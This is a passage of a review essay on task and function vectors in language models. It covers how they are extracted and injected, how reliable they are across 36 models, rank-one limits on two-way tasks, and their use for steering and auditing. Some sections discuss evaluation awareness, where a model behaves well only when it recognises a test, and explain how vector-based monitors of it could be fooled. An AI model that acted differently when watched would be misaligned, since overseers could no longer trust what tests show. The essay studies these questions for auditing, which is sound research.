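# The reliability of task vectors for steering and auditing language models

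## What task vectors are and what would make them reliable

A task vector is a list of numbers that researchers copy out of a language model while it performs a task. When they put those numbers back into the model while it processes other text, it will often perform the task again, even though the new text doesn't specify the task. Two research groups reported this independently in 2023. Other researchers build vectors similarly to change how truthful a model is or how often it refuses requests, and to find out whether it recognises that someone is testing it.

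The technique requires only access to the model's internals and a few dozen prompts, with no retraining. That makes it attractive both for changing what a model does and for checking what is going on inside it before release. A vector could be dependable enough for one use and useless for the other.

### One prompt, layer by layer

Given the prompt "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a competent language model continues with "Lima". It infers the rule from the two examples without any change to its weights, the numbers set during training. This ability is called in-context learning. The worked examples are called demonstrations, and "Peru" is the query. A prompt with no demonstrations, such as "Peru →", is called a zero-shot prompt. This one doesn't indicate whether the model should name the capital or, for example, describe the country.

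The model splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector. In Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small open model, each vector has 4,096 numbers, and 32 layers revise it in turn. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how every layer reads from a running total, called the residual stream, and adds its own result back in. At any depth, the stream is therefore the original token vector plus everything the earlier layers have added. The list of numbers at one layer and one token is called an activation. Because layers work by addition, a researcher can also add a vector to an activation, and the later layers will process the sum like any other activation.

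Each layer has two kinds of component. A small neural network works on each token separately. Attention heads move information between tokens: a head reads from the stream at an earlier token and writes to the stream at the current one. The heads in a layer run in parallel and each adds its output independently. For the last token of a prompt, the update at layer $\ell$ is

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

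where $h$ is the activation, $m_\ell$ is the output of the small network and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of head number $j$.

The final arrow in the capitals prompt means very little by itself, yet the model has to produce "Lima" from that position. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) point out in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that the prediction depends only on the last layer's vector at the last token, so everything relevant has to get there somehow. The attention heads must bring in both the query and the rule. Somewhere in the middle layers, then, the arrow's activation plausibly contains something that amounts to "give the capital". The extraction methods are meant to isolate it.

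### Three ways to extract a vector

The most direct approach is to copy one activation whole. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that a model $T$, given demonstrations $S$ and a query $x$, does its work in two stages:

$$T([S,x]) = f(x;\, \mathcal{A}(S))$$

The first $L$ layers carry out $\mathcal{A}$, which compresses the demonstrations into a vector $\theta = \mathcal{A}(S)$. The remaining layers carry out $f$, which applies the rule in $\theta$ to the query. If this is right, the activation at the final arrow after layer $L$ is the task vector, and copying it into a prompt without demonstrations should be enough for the remaining layers to apply the rule.

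The model could pass this test in two ways even if $\theta$ did not encode the rule, and the procedure prevents both. First, the early layers can attend to the query, so an activation copied from a prompt ending in "Kenya →" might already contain "Nairobi". Hendel and colleagues therefore extract $\theta$ from a prompt with a dummy query, such as "Peru", and test it on "Kenya". (They also tried blocking attention to the query, which worked poorly.) Second, the later layers could use the demonstrations instead of $\theta$. The test prompt therefore has no demonstrations, only "Kenya →", and when the model reaches layer $L$ the researchers overwrite the arrow's activation with $\theta$. The later layers can still attend to "Kenya". If the model outputs "Nairobi" with the overwrite but not without it, $\theta$ supplied the rule. The researchers chose $L$ by trying different layers on a development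 set of queries.

An activation copied whole contains a good deal besides the task. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, looked for the particular attention heads that transport the task and built a vector from those alone. For the capitals task, it goes like this:

1. Run the model on 100 correct prompts, each with ten demonstrations, and average every head's output at the final token. Write $\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$ for the average output of head $j$ in layer $\ell$ on task $t$.
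2. Spoil a prompt by shuffling its answers: "France → Tokyo, Japan → Lima, Peru → Paris, Kenya →". The examples no longer demonstrate any rule, so "Nairobi" becomes less likely.
3. Run the model on the spoiled prompt $\tilde p$, replace a single head's output with its average from the correct prompts, and measure how far the probability of the right answer $y$ rises. This is the head's causal indirect effect: $$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}) = f(\tilde p \mid a_{\ell j} := \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y] - f(\tilde p)[y]$$
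4. Average that effect over many spoiled prompts and many tasks, and keep the highest-scoring heads as a set $A$.
5. Add up those heads' average outputs on the task: $$v_t = \sum_{a_{\ell j} \in A} \bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}$$

The result is a function vector. As an invented example of the third step, if "Nairobi" has probability 0.10 on the spoiled prompt and 0.25 after the replacement, the head scores 0.15. Shuffling is a good way to spoil the prompt because it leaves the format and the city names in place, so a head that only signals "the answer is a city" should score low. The control is imperfect because, as Todd and colleagues acknowledge, a model can sometimes guess the task from wrong answers.

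The scoring averages over tasks, so the same heads are used for every task. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, ten were enough. The capitals vector differs from the antonyms vector because those ten heads produce different average outputs on the two kinds of prompt. To inject a vector, the researchers add it to the final token's activation, $h' = h + v_t$, about a third of the way up the model. The vector built from selected heads worked better than their simpler first method, which added the average of the entire activation over many prompts.

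Neither procedure asks what the model's activity looks like when the task is absent. The third method does, by subtracting one average from another. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, ran 15 prompts with correct demonstrations and 15 zero-shot prompts, and took the difference at the final token:

$$v = \mathbb{E}[h^{(\text{with examples})}] - \mathbb{E}[h^{(\text{without})}]$$

Injection then adds a multiple of the vector, $h' = h + \alpha v$, where $\alpha$ sets the strength. Subtraction removes whatever the two sets of prompts have in common but keeps every difference between them. Prompts with demonstrations are also longer and more repetitive than prompts without, so $v$ may well contain traces of those differences along with the task. Nadaf also calls these vectors "function vectors", although the method doesn't select attention heads, so two papers on "function vectors"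 may have measured different things.

Difference-of-averages is the important method for safety work because it does not require a task. It needs only two contrasting sets of text, such as polite and rude, true and false, or test questions and ordinary requests. The general term for the resulting vector is "steering vector".

The term "task vector" also has an older, separate meaning. In *Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022), Ilharco, Ribeiro and colleagues used it for a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. That kind of task vector is an edit to the model itself rather than a pattern in its activity.

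Researchers still have only theories about what a vector extracted from demonstrations is. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, conjecture that it acts as a single demonstration, a weighted sum of the originals. On this view, injecting the capitals vector before "Kenya" is like showing the model one composite country with one composite capital. They derive this for simplified transformers and find patterns consistent with it in real ones. The conjecture is useful partly because it predicts that task vectors will fail on rules too complicated for one example to convey. New extraction methods keep appearing, and *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2026) observes that existing ones vary widely in where and how they extract the vector. It argues that the field needs a direct criterion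 of quality.

### An extraction and an injection with invented numbers

Suppose a model whose activations have three numbers instead of thousands. All the figures here are invented. At some middle layer, two prompts with country-capital demonstrations give these activations at the final arrow:

- (2, 5, 1)
- (4, 3, 1)

Their average is (3, 4, 1). Two zero-shot prompts give:

- (3, 1, 2)
- (1, 1, 2)

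Their average is (2, 1, 2). Subtracting gives the vector $v$ = (1, 3, −1). Most of the difference is in the second number, which is presumably where this toy model represents the task.

Suppose we now run "Kenya →" with no demonstrations, and the arrow's activation is (2, 0, 2). Injecting $v$ at strength 1 changes it to (3, 3, 1), which is close to the average for prompts that had demonstrations, so the later layers may produce "Nairobi". At strength 5 the activation becomes (7, 15, −3), which is very different from any activation in the original prompts, and we can't predict how the model will behave. The copying method would instead replace (2, 0, 2) with, for example, (2, 5, 1).

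Layer and strength are therefore part of the intervention, and published results set them in different ways. Hendel and colleagues pick a layer on development data, and their method has no strength setting because it overwrites the activation instead of adding to it. Todd and colleagues mostly fix the layer at a third of the model's depth and add the vector once, unscaled. Nadaf tries eight strengths from 0.5 to 5, refines around the best, and reports the best accuracy over all strengths and layers. On a 32-layer model that is at least 256 settings, and the best result overstates the vector's accuracy unless someone checks the winning setting on fresh queries. The best result is a reasonable measure of what a vector *can* do, but a developer who has to fix the setting before deployment should expect somewhat lower accuracy.

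### Writing to the model and reading from it

Steering, the use discussed so far, means changing a model's activations and observing how its output changes. In auditing, the auditor reads the activations without changing them and tries to infer what the model is doing or how it represents its situation.

Researchers usually read information from a model's activations with a probe. *Probing Classifiers* (2021) describes a probe as a separately trained classifier $g$ that takes the model's activation at some layer, $f_l(x)$, and predicts a property of the input. If the predictions are accurate, the activations contain information about the property. The measured accuracy depends on the probe and the data the researcher chose to train and test it, as well as on the model.

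A vector from a difference of averages can also serve as a simple probe. An activation's score is the sum of its numbers, each multiplied by the matching number in $v$. In the invented example, the prompts with demonstrations score 16 and 12 and the ones without score 4 and 2, so a threshold of 8.5, halfway between the two averages, separates the two groups. The bare "Kenya →" scores 0, but injection at strength 1 raises its score to 11, above the threshold.

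The score had to rise by exactly 11, because adding $v$ to any activation raises its score by the dot product of $v$ with itself. The increase therefore doesn't show that the injection worked or that the probe is accurate, and it would be the same even if the model went on to produce an unrelated word. We have to judge the steering by the model's output and test the probe on unmodified activations.

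In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) distinguishes two kinds of evidence about what an internal state represents. The first, *information*, concerns what causes the state. If a pattern appears when the input mentions cats, perhaps it represents cats. The second, *use*, concerns what the state causes. If amplifying the pattern makes the model talk about cats, that is also some evidence that it represents cats. Probing provides the first kind of evidence and injection the second.

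Probing and steering give the best evidence together. Chalmers cites a network trained on the board game Othello, where researchers could decode from the activations which squares held black tiles. That correlation might have been a coincidence, but when they edited the activations to represent a black tile as white, the network's moves changed to suit a white tile. Few cases are this clear. Activations can contain information that doesn't affect the model's behavior, in which case a probe will find it but steering will not work. An injected vector can also change the output through a mechanism the model doesn't normally use, in which case steering works but the vector is a poor guide to ordinary activity. A vector that works for steering may therefore fail as a detector, and vice versa.

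### What a reliable vector would have to do

To be reliable, a task vector must at least work. For the capitals task, the model should name capitals more often with the vector than without it, and ideally about as often as with real demonstrations in the prompt. Studies count successes differently, so their reported rates need careful reading. Todd and colleagues test only on queries that the model already answers correctly when given ten demonstrations, so their percentages are shares of an existing ability. Nadaf analyzes a task further if steering gets more than 10% of answers right, which is a low bar for reliability.

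The vector should also work in contexts other than the one it came from. A vector extracted from prompts with arrows might depend on the arrows, so Todd and colleagues tried their vectors on ordinary sentences. Given an opening about what comes to mind when you think of the Netherlands, GPT-J continued with tulips, windmills and cheese, but with the capitals vector added it continued with Amsterdam. Nadaf considers this the relevant test for safety, because if an intervention works on only one phrasing, anyone can get around it by rephrasing. That seems right, and it applies to reading a model's representations as well. Herrmann and Levinstein ask that a belief-like representation give the same answer when the same content is worded differently (coherence) and that one decoding method work across subjects (uniformity).

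A reliable task vector should also affect only the intended task. The vector for translating English words into French sometimes led GPT-J to translate the whole sentence after supplying the one word, so Todd and colleagues concluded that the vector had captured more than the task in the demonstrations. A vector might also make a model worse at unrelated things. The effect might even have nothing to do with the intended concept, because any sufficiently large disturbance in the middle of a network changes the output somehow. Researchers can test for this with a control vector of similar size that is unrelated to the concept. If the control vector produces the same change, they have learned that the model is easy to disturb, but not much about the concept.

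For auditing, a reading must match what the model is doing. This is the hardest of the four tests to run, and high accuracy on a dataset is not enough to pass it. Herrmann and Levinstein describe probes that Azaria and Mitchell trained to detect when a model internally registers a statement as true. The probes did very well on sentences like "Paris is the capital of France", but the dataset had no sentences containing "not". When Herrmann and Levinstein added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, even after the probes had received some training on other negated sentences. The probes had detected something other than truth that coincided with it on the original data.

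A positive result on this test may also apply to fewer tasks than it seems to. The philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed that a pattern of activations represents a property only if the system uses the information to perform a task. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that this makes every such finding relative to a task, and so less general. Evidence that a model uses a pattern to complete lists of capitals doesn't establish whether it uses the same pattern when a traveller asks where to find an embassy.

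### "Name the capital" and "I am being tested"

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or unstated, that it is being tested. Developers worry that a model which recognises tests might behave well only during them, and vectors seem well suited to detecting or suppressing this recognition. The usual method is to subtract the average activations on ordinary prompts from the average on test prompts, then inject or read the difference. Evidence about task vectors may not apply to test-recognition vectors, even though both are built this way.

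"Name the capital" is a rule for turning an input into an output, whereas "I am being tested" is a claim about the situation that can be true or false and doesn't specify an action. Calling the second a "belief" need not imply a mind. Chalmers suggests a thin notion of such states on which even a thermostat represents the temperature and has a target for it. Even on this notion, representing that something is the case differs from having it as a goal. In Chalmers's example, one system represents that a war has broken out and another has war as its goal.

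This means that a vector for a belief has no known correct output to check it against. If the capitals vector works, the model outputs "Nairobi" for "Kenya", and a script can check that. But a model that has come to believe it is being tested might refuse more, take more care, remark on the artificial scenario, or carry on exactly as before, depending on the rest of its internal state. Herrmann and Levinstein make this point about beliefs in general. It is easy to check whether a model uses a grammatical representation, because switching "people" from plural to singular should change the next word from "are" to "is". A belief, however, affects the output only in combination with other things, such as the model's goals. A model set on telling the truth and a model set on deceiving would both do better with accurate beliefs, but they would behave quite differently.

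Another problem is that a model can represent a topic without holding the related belief. A teacher who asks for help marking exams will presumably activate whatever concept of testing the model has, without the model believing that it is being tested. Chalmers argues that concepts alone never settle this, since the same concepts occur in an instruction to do something and an instruction not to do it. A vector built from test prompts might track the topic, or the tidy formatting common in benchmark questions, and still perfectly separate the test prompts from the others.

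The labels are also a problem. Training a probe requires a correct label for each example, and an auditor wants to find out whether the model *took* a prompt for a test. Researchers know only whether the prompt came from one. If the model mistakes a real request for a test, a probe that agrees with the label is wrong about the model. Researchers can reasonably assume that a good model gets statements like "Paris is in France" right, and Herrmann and Levinstein base their accuracy requirement on that assumption. The assumption is much weaker for realistic tests, which their designers try to make indistinguishable from ordinary use.

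So results about tasks apply to test recognition only by inference. Problems that come from how both vectors are built probably carry over. If a difference of averages picks up prompt length along with the capitals task, it can pick up formatting along with test recognition, and sensitivity to layer and strength is likely to be a problem in both cases. Successes are harder to transfer. If Dong and colleagues are right that a task vector works by standing in for a demonstration, its success depends on having input-output pairs to demonstrate, which a model's belief about its situation doesn't provide.

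## How often an injected vector reproduces the task, and why some tasks defeat it

The two 2023 papers reported good results on a small number of models. Hendel and colleagues tested seven open models, with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, on 18 simple tasks such as naming the next letter of the alphabet or translating a word from French. When a single vector replaced the demonstrations, the models kept around 80–90% of the accuracy they had with demonstrations. With neither the vector nor the demonstrations, accuracy was 10–20%.

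The researchers also tested whether the vector would override demonstrations of a different task. When they showed a model examples of putting verbs into the past tense while injecting the vector for "-ing" forms, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. In two similar tests, on letters and lists, it performed the injected task 77% and 78% of the time.

On six tasks, injecting Todd and colleagues' function vectors raised accuracy on prompts without demonstrations from 5.5% to 57.5% for GPT-J and from 8.2% to 83.8% for the much larger Llama 2 70B. On 34 further tasks, the two models reached 46.1% and 74.2%. These percentages are shares of what each model can do with demonstrations, so on the first six tasks GPT-J still failed at more than two-fifths of what it could otherwise do. The vectors therefore only partly replaced the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues warned that they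 had tested only one-token answers and that harder tasks might not fit into one vector.

### The same methods on 36 models

The 2023 papers together covered eleven models. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. Their 11 tasks all consist of word pairs: antonyms, past tenses, capitals, and translation between English and four European languages in each direction. The original papers had succeeded on these kinds of task, so the choice of task is unlikely to explain failures. Da Silva and colleagues also scored each vector relative to the same model's accuracy with five demonstrations, so a model wasn't penalized for knowing little Italian.

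They searched much harder for good settings than the original authors had. They tried every layer for both task vectors and function vectors. For function vectors, they also tried eight strengths from 0.5 to 64 and eight sizes for the set of attention heads, from 2 to 1,024. This gave 2,048 function-vector settings per task on a 32-layer model, and they reported the best. They also reported results for function vectors at roughly the original defaults, with strength 1 and a small set of heads, but still at the best layer.

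Function vectors with default settings passed 90% of five-example accuracy in 20% of the model-task pairs, compared with 52% for function vectors after the search and 35% for task vectors. At a threshold of 75%, the shares were 37%, 68% and 54%, in the same order, and at 50% they were 47%, 76% and 69%. The vectors fully matched the demonstrations in only 12%, 28% and 16% of pairs.

The 90% standard is demanding, and the average results that Todd and colleagues published for GPT-J and Llama 2 70B would both have missed it. The weakest results are more worrying, because about a quarter of the pairs didn't reach half of what five examples in the prompt achieve, even after a search over thousands of settings. These results probably overstate how well the vectors work, since Da Silva and colleagues took the highest of 2,048 scores, each from only 50 word pairs.

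The replication also undermines the idea behind function vectors, that a few attention heads carry the task. In Mistral-7B v0.3, the capitals vector did little until it included 128 heads, and kept improving up to 512, half the heads in the model. Elsewhere, grammar, facts and translation into English worked best with few heads, while translation out of English needed 64 or 128. GPT-J, the main model in the original paper, seems to have been a lucky choice, because the same few heads matter for all its tasks, whereas in Llama-3.1-8B the important heads differ from task to task.

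Post-training, the additional training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant, made function vectors work better on average, especially where the base model had done badly, but made task vectors work worse. If both methods captured the same task representation, strengthening it should have helped both. Da Silva and colleagues suggest that instruction training may spread the information over more attention heads, which fits their finding that post-trained models gained most when the function vector included many heads.

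Task vectors worked reasonably well in all seven of the models with 13 billion weights or more. But the models people deploy are post-trained as well as large, and task vectors tended to work less well in post-trained models. The researchers also compared the models' numbers of layers and heads, vocabularies and other design features, and found no pattern that explained which models were hard to steer, so at present the only way to find out whether a vector works in a given model is to try it.

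### What a search for each model costs

On a 32-layer model, testing 2,048 settings on 50 queries takes about 100,000 runs on very short prompts, which is a manageable amount of computation. The main drawback is that the search needs queries with known answers. Somebody who has 50 correct answers could put five of them in the prompt and get 100% of the benchmark accuracy without searching. For ordinary tasks, I think the vector is mainly an instrument for studying models and only occasionally a practical tool, for instance where shorter prompts would save a lot of money.

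The problem is worse for a model's recognition that it is being tested, because there is no correct output to tune against. A developer could tune against a visible sign, such as how often the model remarks that a scenario looks artificial, but the search would then favour whichever setting best removes the remarks, even if the model still recognises the test. The developer would also have to repeat the search for every new model, since the best layer, strength and number of heads all varied between models.

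In about a third of all the pairs (the gap between 20% and 52%), a function vector fell short of the 90% standard at the default settings but met it after tuning. A single failed injection is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks a usable representation of the task.

### What one blended example cannot convey

A single vector may be unable to reproduce some tasks, however well the researcher tunes it. Dong and colleagues derive such a limit from their conjecture that a task vector acts like one example made by combining the demonstrations.

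Treat each word as a vector, and suppose that a task is a matrix $W$ that turns an input $x$ into its answer $y = Wx$. The derivation uses a simplified transformer whose attention is linear. Given demonstrations $(x_1, y_1), \dots, (x_n, y_n)$, the best such a model can do with one layer is to estimate the matrix by adding up products of answers and inputs:

$$\hat W \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i x_i^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y \propto \sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i\,(x_i \cdot x)$$

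The model mixes the demonstrated answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the new query. With many varied demonstrations, this weighted mixing can approximate any matrix.

Now replace the demonstrations with one blended example. Its input is $x_\beta = \sum_i \beta_i x_i$ and its answer is $y_\beta = \sum_i \beta_i y_i$, where the $\beta_i$ are the weights of the blend. The sum shrinks to a single term:

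$$\hat W \propto y_\beta x_\beta^\top \qquad\text{so}\qquad \hat y \propto y_\beta\,(x_\beta \cdot x)$$

Since $x_\beta \cdot x$ is a number, every prediction is the vector $y_\beta$ multiplied by that number. The predictions therefore all lie on one line through the origin, which means the matrix that produces them has rank one.

The limit is clear in what Dong and colleagues call a bijection task, which combines a task with its inverse, as in "a → A, B → b, c → C, D →", where the answer is "d". The model must turn $x$ into $y$ and also $y$ into $x$. All outputs of a rank-one matrix lie on one line through the origin, so if such a matrix does both, $y = cx$ for some number $c$. Applying the matrix twice multiplies $x$ by $c^2$ and must give $x$ back, so $c$ is 1 or −1. A single blended example can therefore handle only pairs whose two words have identical or exactly opposite vectors.

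Here is a small case with invented numbers. Let "a" be (1, 0) and "A" be (0, 1), with one demonstration in each direction.

- With both demonstrations available, the estimated matrix swaps the two numbers. "a" gives (0, 1), which is "A", and "A" gives (1, 0), which is "a". Both are right.
- An equal blend has input (0.5, 0.5) and answer (0.5, 0.5). The query "a" now gives (0.25, 0.25), which is no closer to "A" than to "a".
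- A blend weighted 0.8 to 0.2 towards "a → A" has input (0.8, 0.2) and answer (0.2, 0.8). The query "a" gives (0.16, 0.64), so the model correctly answers "A". The query "A" gives (0.04, 0.16), so it answers "A" again, which is wrong.

Any blend with positive weights fails on at least one of the two queries. (A negative weight would rescue this tiny example, by making the two letters into opposites.)

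The theorem can't apply literally to a real language model, because it would rule out tasks that a single vector can reproduce. The vectors for Nairobi and Lima presumably don't lie on one line, yet a capitals vector can produce both names. The later layers must be looking up the capital, with the vector only indicating what to look up. On this looser reading, one vector can select one kind of lookup, and it fails on a two-way task because the right lookup depends on the query. This reading is plausible, but Dong and colleagues didn't prove it, so support for it must come mainly from their experiments on real models.

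### Two-way tasks in real models

Dong and colleagues tested Llama-7B on a set of tasks in one direction, in reverse, and with both directions mixed. Each cell below gives accuracy with ten demonstrations, then accuracy with a task vector.

| Task | One direction | Reverse | Both mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower case and upper case | 100% / 91% | 100% / 99% | 100% / 55% |
| Verb and "-ing" form | 99% / 95% | 100% / 97% | 80% / 41% |
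| Singular and plural | 88% / 78% | 94% / 89% | 76% / 51% |
| English and Italian | 84% / 78% | 82% / 74% | 70% / 47% |
| Present and past tense | 98% / 91% | 99% / 96% | 52% / 33% |

Upper and lower case is the cleanest test, because the model performs perfectly with demonstrations in all three versions. The vector does well in each direction separately but falls to 55% when they are mixed. When it fails, the model picks the right letter but gets its case wrong, as the small case would suggest. The tense result is much less informative. The model does badly on the mixed version even with demonstrations, so the vector may have failed because the model had not worked out the task.

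The two exceptions also roughly fit the theory. Copying a letter, where input and answer are identical, reached 98% with a vector. Antonyms, whose vectors might be roughly opposite, reached 73% with a vector and 83% with demonstrations. The antonym result is somewhat weak evidence for the theory, because nobody had shown independently that "happy" and "sad" have opposite vectors in this model.

If a task vector acts as a single example, it works better than a typical real one. On grammatical tasks in Llama-13B, one real demonstration gave 56% accuracy, while a task vector with no demonstrations in the prompt gave 85%. The vector may be more useful than any of the demonstrations it combines because it averages out whatever is peculiar to each one.

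As a remedy, Dong and colleagues propose injecting several vectors. They put real demonstrations back into the prompt and overwrite the activation at every arrow, each with a vector from a different set of examples. With four demonstrations, accuracy on the mixed tasks was 67.2% with no injection, 70.4% with one vector at the final arrow and 72.5% with vectors at all the arrows. The extra vectors therefore added about two points, and the method loses the main advantage of task vectors, which was that the prompt needed no demonstrations.

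### How the vector forms

The blended-example theory is only about tasks, so it can't explain why the same one-way task works in one model and fails in another. We also need to know how models learn to form these vectors.

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, tested the blending idea directly on function vectors, mainly in the small model Gemma-2-2B. They let the final token attend to only one demonstration at a time and extracted a vector for each. The weighted sum of these vectors that best matched the full prompt's vector had an average cosine similarity to it of at least 0.925, where 1 means the two point in exactly the same direction. Injecting the weighted sum also recovered most of the full vector's effect. This supports the conjecture's account of how the vector forms, but it doesn't test whether the later layers then treat the vector as an example.

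The weights depend on what the examples show. In ordinary prompts, the relevant heads mostly give more weight to recent examples. When Wang and colleagues mixed in ambiguous examples, compatible with either changing a character or copying it, the heads gave more attention to the unambiguous ones. This difference grew when the examples could attend to one another. A model can therefore partly compensate for poor demonstrations.

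A rise in accuracy after injection doesn't prove that a vector encodes the intended task, as the forum post *the imposters among us function vectors that ace every check* illustrates. The task was to shift a month forward by a fixed number of months. The vectors came from Llama-3.2-3B, using prompts that contained only a few distinct months. Vectors from separate halves of the prompts were nearly identical, and injecting them tripled accuracy, but they encoded a different rule: output a month next to the queried one, whatever the size of the shift.

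The unevenness between models may come from training. In *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial tasks such as linear regression, in which the model must infer a linear rule from input-output pairs. Task vectors formed, but in most configurations they were noisy, and in deeper models the task information seemed to spread across layers. In a three-layer model, the average squared error with an injected vector was about 0.25, compared with 1.2 for random predictions, though the model did somewhat better with the demonstrations themselves.

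Yang and colleagues found no task vectors when they put a separator, like an arrow, between input and answer in their training data. This is hard to reconcile with Dong and colleagues' derivation, which places task vectors at that arrow. Yang and colleagues suspect that a pretrained language model uses the arrow because it has already learned what arrows mean. The two groups' models differ in their attention and in how they mark positions, so the result doesn't refute the derivation, but the derivation probably explains less about the origin of task vectors in real models than it first appears to.

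Yang and colleagues also produced strong vectors deliberately, by adding a term to the training objective that penalises mistakes the model makes when it has only an injected vector to work from. The resulting models did about as well with a vector as with demonstrations. Ordinary training includes no such term. Dong and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from theory. In their simplified transformers, task vectors reduce the error only when training randomly deletes parts of the input and the vectors serve as spare copies. If task vectors are a by-product of this sort, there is no reason to expect every model to form good ones, which makes the results of the 36-model replication less surprising.

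### Better ways to extract and inject

Alternatively, the models may have good task representations that the original recipes extract badly. In *Fast & Faithful Function Vectors*, Pham, Segeler and colleagues (2026) changed two steps of the function-vector recipe and tested the effect on Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B.

The first change is a new way to choose the heads. Pham and colleagues, whose vectors come from written instructions instead of demonstrations, work backwards from the model's answer in a single pass to estimate how much each head relied on the words that define the task, such as "country" in "Predict the country of the capital city". This was about 500 times faster than testing the heads one at a time, and it raised average accuracy by up to 19 percentage points.

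Pham and colleagues also change where they inject, returning each head's average output to that head instead of inserting one summed vector. This gained up to 16 points and removes the need to search for a layer, which addresses part of the practical complaint above.

Returning each output to the place it came from matters. In *Comparing Bottom-Up and Top-Down Steering Approaches on In-Context Learning Tasks*, Brumley, Kwon and colleagues (2024) added the same summed vector at several layers, which made Llama 2-Chat 7B worse at precise tasks such as naming capitals.

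Some of the remaining errors are also less serious than they look. When Pham and colleagues examined 41 failures on antonyms, 17 were synonyms of the expected answer, such as "bad" for "evil", nine were prefixes like "un-" that could have begun a valid antonym, and only 15 were real failures. Studies that accept a single correct word will therefore understate how often a vector works. This should affect the 36-model replication less, because it compared the vectors with five-example prompts scored in the same way.

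These improvements show that the standard method misses some of the task information in a model, but they don't overturn the replication. Pham and colleagues used three models, none with more than 8 billion parameters. They kept only tasks that the models could already do, and averaged over the five best instructions for each task. The gain from choosing attention heads differently also disappeared when they picked a separate set of heads for each task, so it comes from finding one set that works for every task.

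The two selection methods choose mostly different heads, and mostly different sets of heads can give similar accuracy. For auditing, this means that successful steering doesn't show that the researcher has found the only place where the model represents the task.

A small change in how heads are chosen can make an injected vector fail. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) describes another way to choose heads with less compute, which ranks them by how far their output on a task departs from a baseline. It needs one run, while the original method needs 448 for each spoiled prompt on GPT-J. When the researchers ranked heads by the raw size of their output, without subtracting the baseline, about half of the top ten heads stayed the same. But accuracy on capitals fell to zero at every strength, because the ranking included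 heads with large outputs unrelated to the task.

Yang, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted*, trained a vector instead of extracting it, adjusting it directly until it produced the right answers. Their vectors were more accurate than extracted ones and worked at arbitrary layers and positions. This is useful for steering because it shows that a suitable vector often exists even where extraction does poorly. Trained vectors are much less useful for auditing, because training finds whatever input makes the later layers behave as desired, and the model may never produce anything like it by itself. An extracted vector at least records something the model computed while doing the task.

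### Precise tasks, broad behaviours and the scope of "not"

Most of the tasks so far have one correct word as the answer. Safety researchers are usually interested in broader behaviours, and the evidence for function vectors is weaker there.

Brumley and colleagues compared function vectors with in-context vectors, which are computed from differences in activations between contrasting examples and added at every layer. Function vectors did clearly better on antonyms, synonyms, capitals and capitalisation, but in-context vectors did better on two behavioural tasks, making toxic sentences harmless and continuing negative sentences in a positive tone. On the second of these, function vectors moved the model's output in the wrong direction. However, in-context vectors built from different examples could give drastically different results, even with the same number of examples and the same strength.

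Brumley and colleagues offer a good explanation for the difference. For each task, they added up the causal effects of the 20 most influential heads, and this total correlated strongly with how well the function vector worked. It was high for capitals and low for detoxification. A vector built from a few heads will miss a behaviour that no small group of heads is responsible for. Adding the vector at a later layer, or at two middle layers, improved the behavioural results by up to 21%, so the vectors did contain some relevant information. This is limited evidence, from one fairly old model and two behaviours. Still, an instruction such as "be honest" has more in common with detoxification than with naming capitals, so success on capitals shouldn't make anyone confident about steering honesty.

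A task can also be precise and still too structured for a vector. Understanding a negated sentence requires finding the negating word and working out its scope, the part of the sentence it affects. In "I do not call customer service often", the negating word is "not" and the scope is "call customer service often". Yanaka and Yamamoto (2026) tested both skills in *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning*.

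One study extracted function vectors and task vectors from ten-example prompts in GPT-J and Qwen3-4B, and tested them only on sentences that the model handled correctly when given the examples. The vectors reached about 90% accuracy in GPT-J and 80% in Qwen at finding the negating word. Their accuracy at identifying the scope of the negation ranged from 0% to 50%, depending on the model, the kind of vector and the answer format. Task vectors generally did better than function vectors on scope.

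The Qwen results are more informative than the GPT-J results because Qwen could do the task from examples, so the vector had an ability to reproduce. With ten examples in the prompt, Qwen marked the scope correctly in 70% to 76% of sentences when it answered by copying out the words or putting brackets around them. GPT-J reached 57% at best, about the same as a simple heuristic, and may never have learned the task.

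Yanaka and Yamamoto give two possible reasons for the failure: the answers are several words long, or the models handle scope poorly. Their experiment can't fully separate these. They also tried a format in which the answer is only the last word of the scope, and the vectors still had little effect on GPT-J, which is some evidence against the first explanation. But the two models scored only 25% and 33% on that format even with examples, so few sentences were left to test. A fairer comparison would need a task that depends on sentence structure, has one-word answers, and is one the model performs well from demonstrations.

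## What happens when the same task is prompted in a different way

People describe a task in a sentence, set it as a multiple-choice question or write it in another language, and they rarely present it as a list of examples. Three groups of researchers have held the task fixed and changed only its presentation. Two found that the vectors differ a great deal between presentations, while the third found that a vector from one presentation works almost as well on another. These results are compatible, but they have different implications for steering and for monitoring.

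### Examples and written instructions

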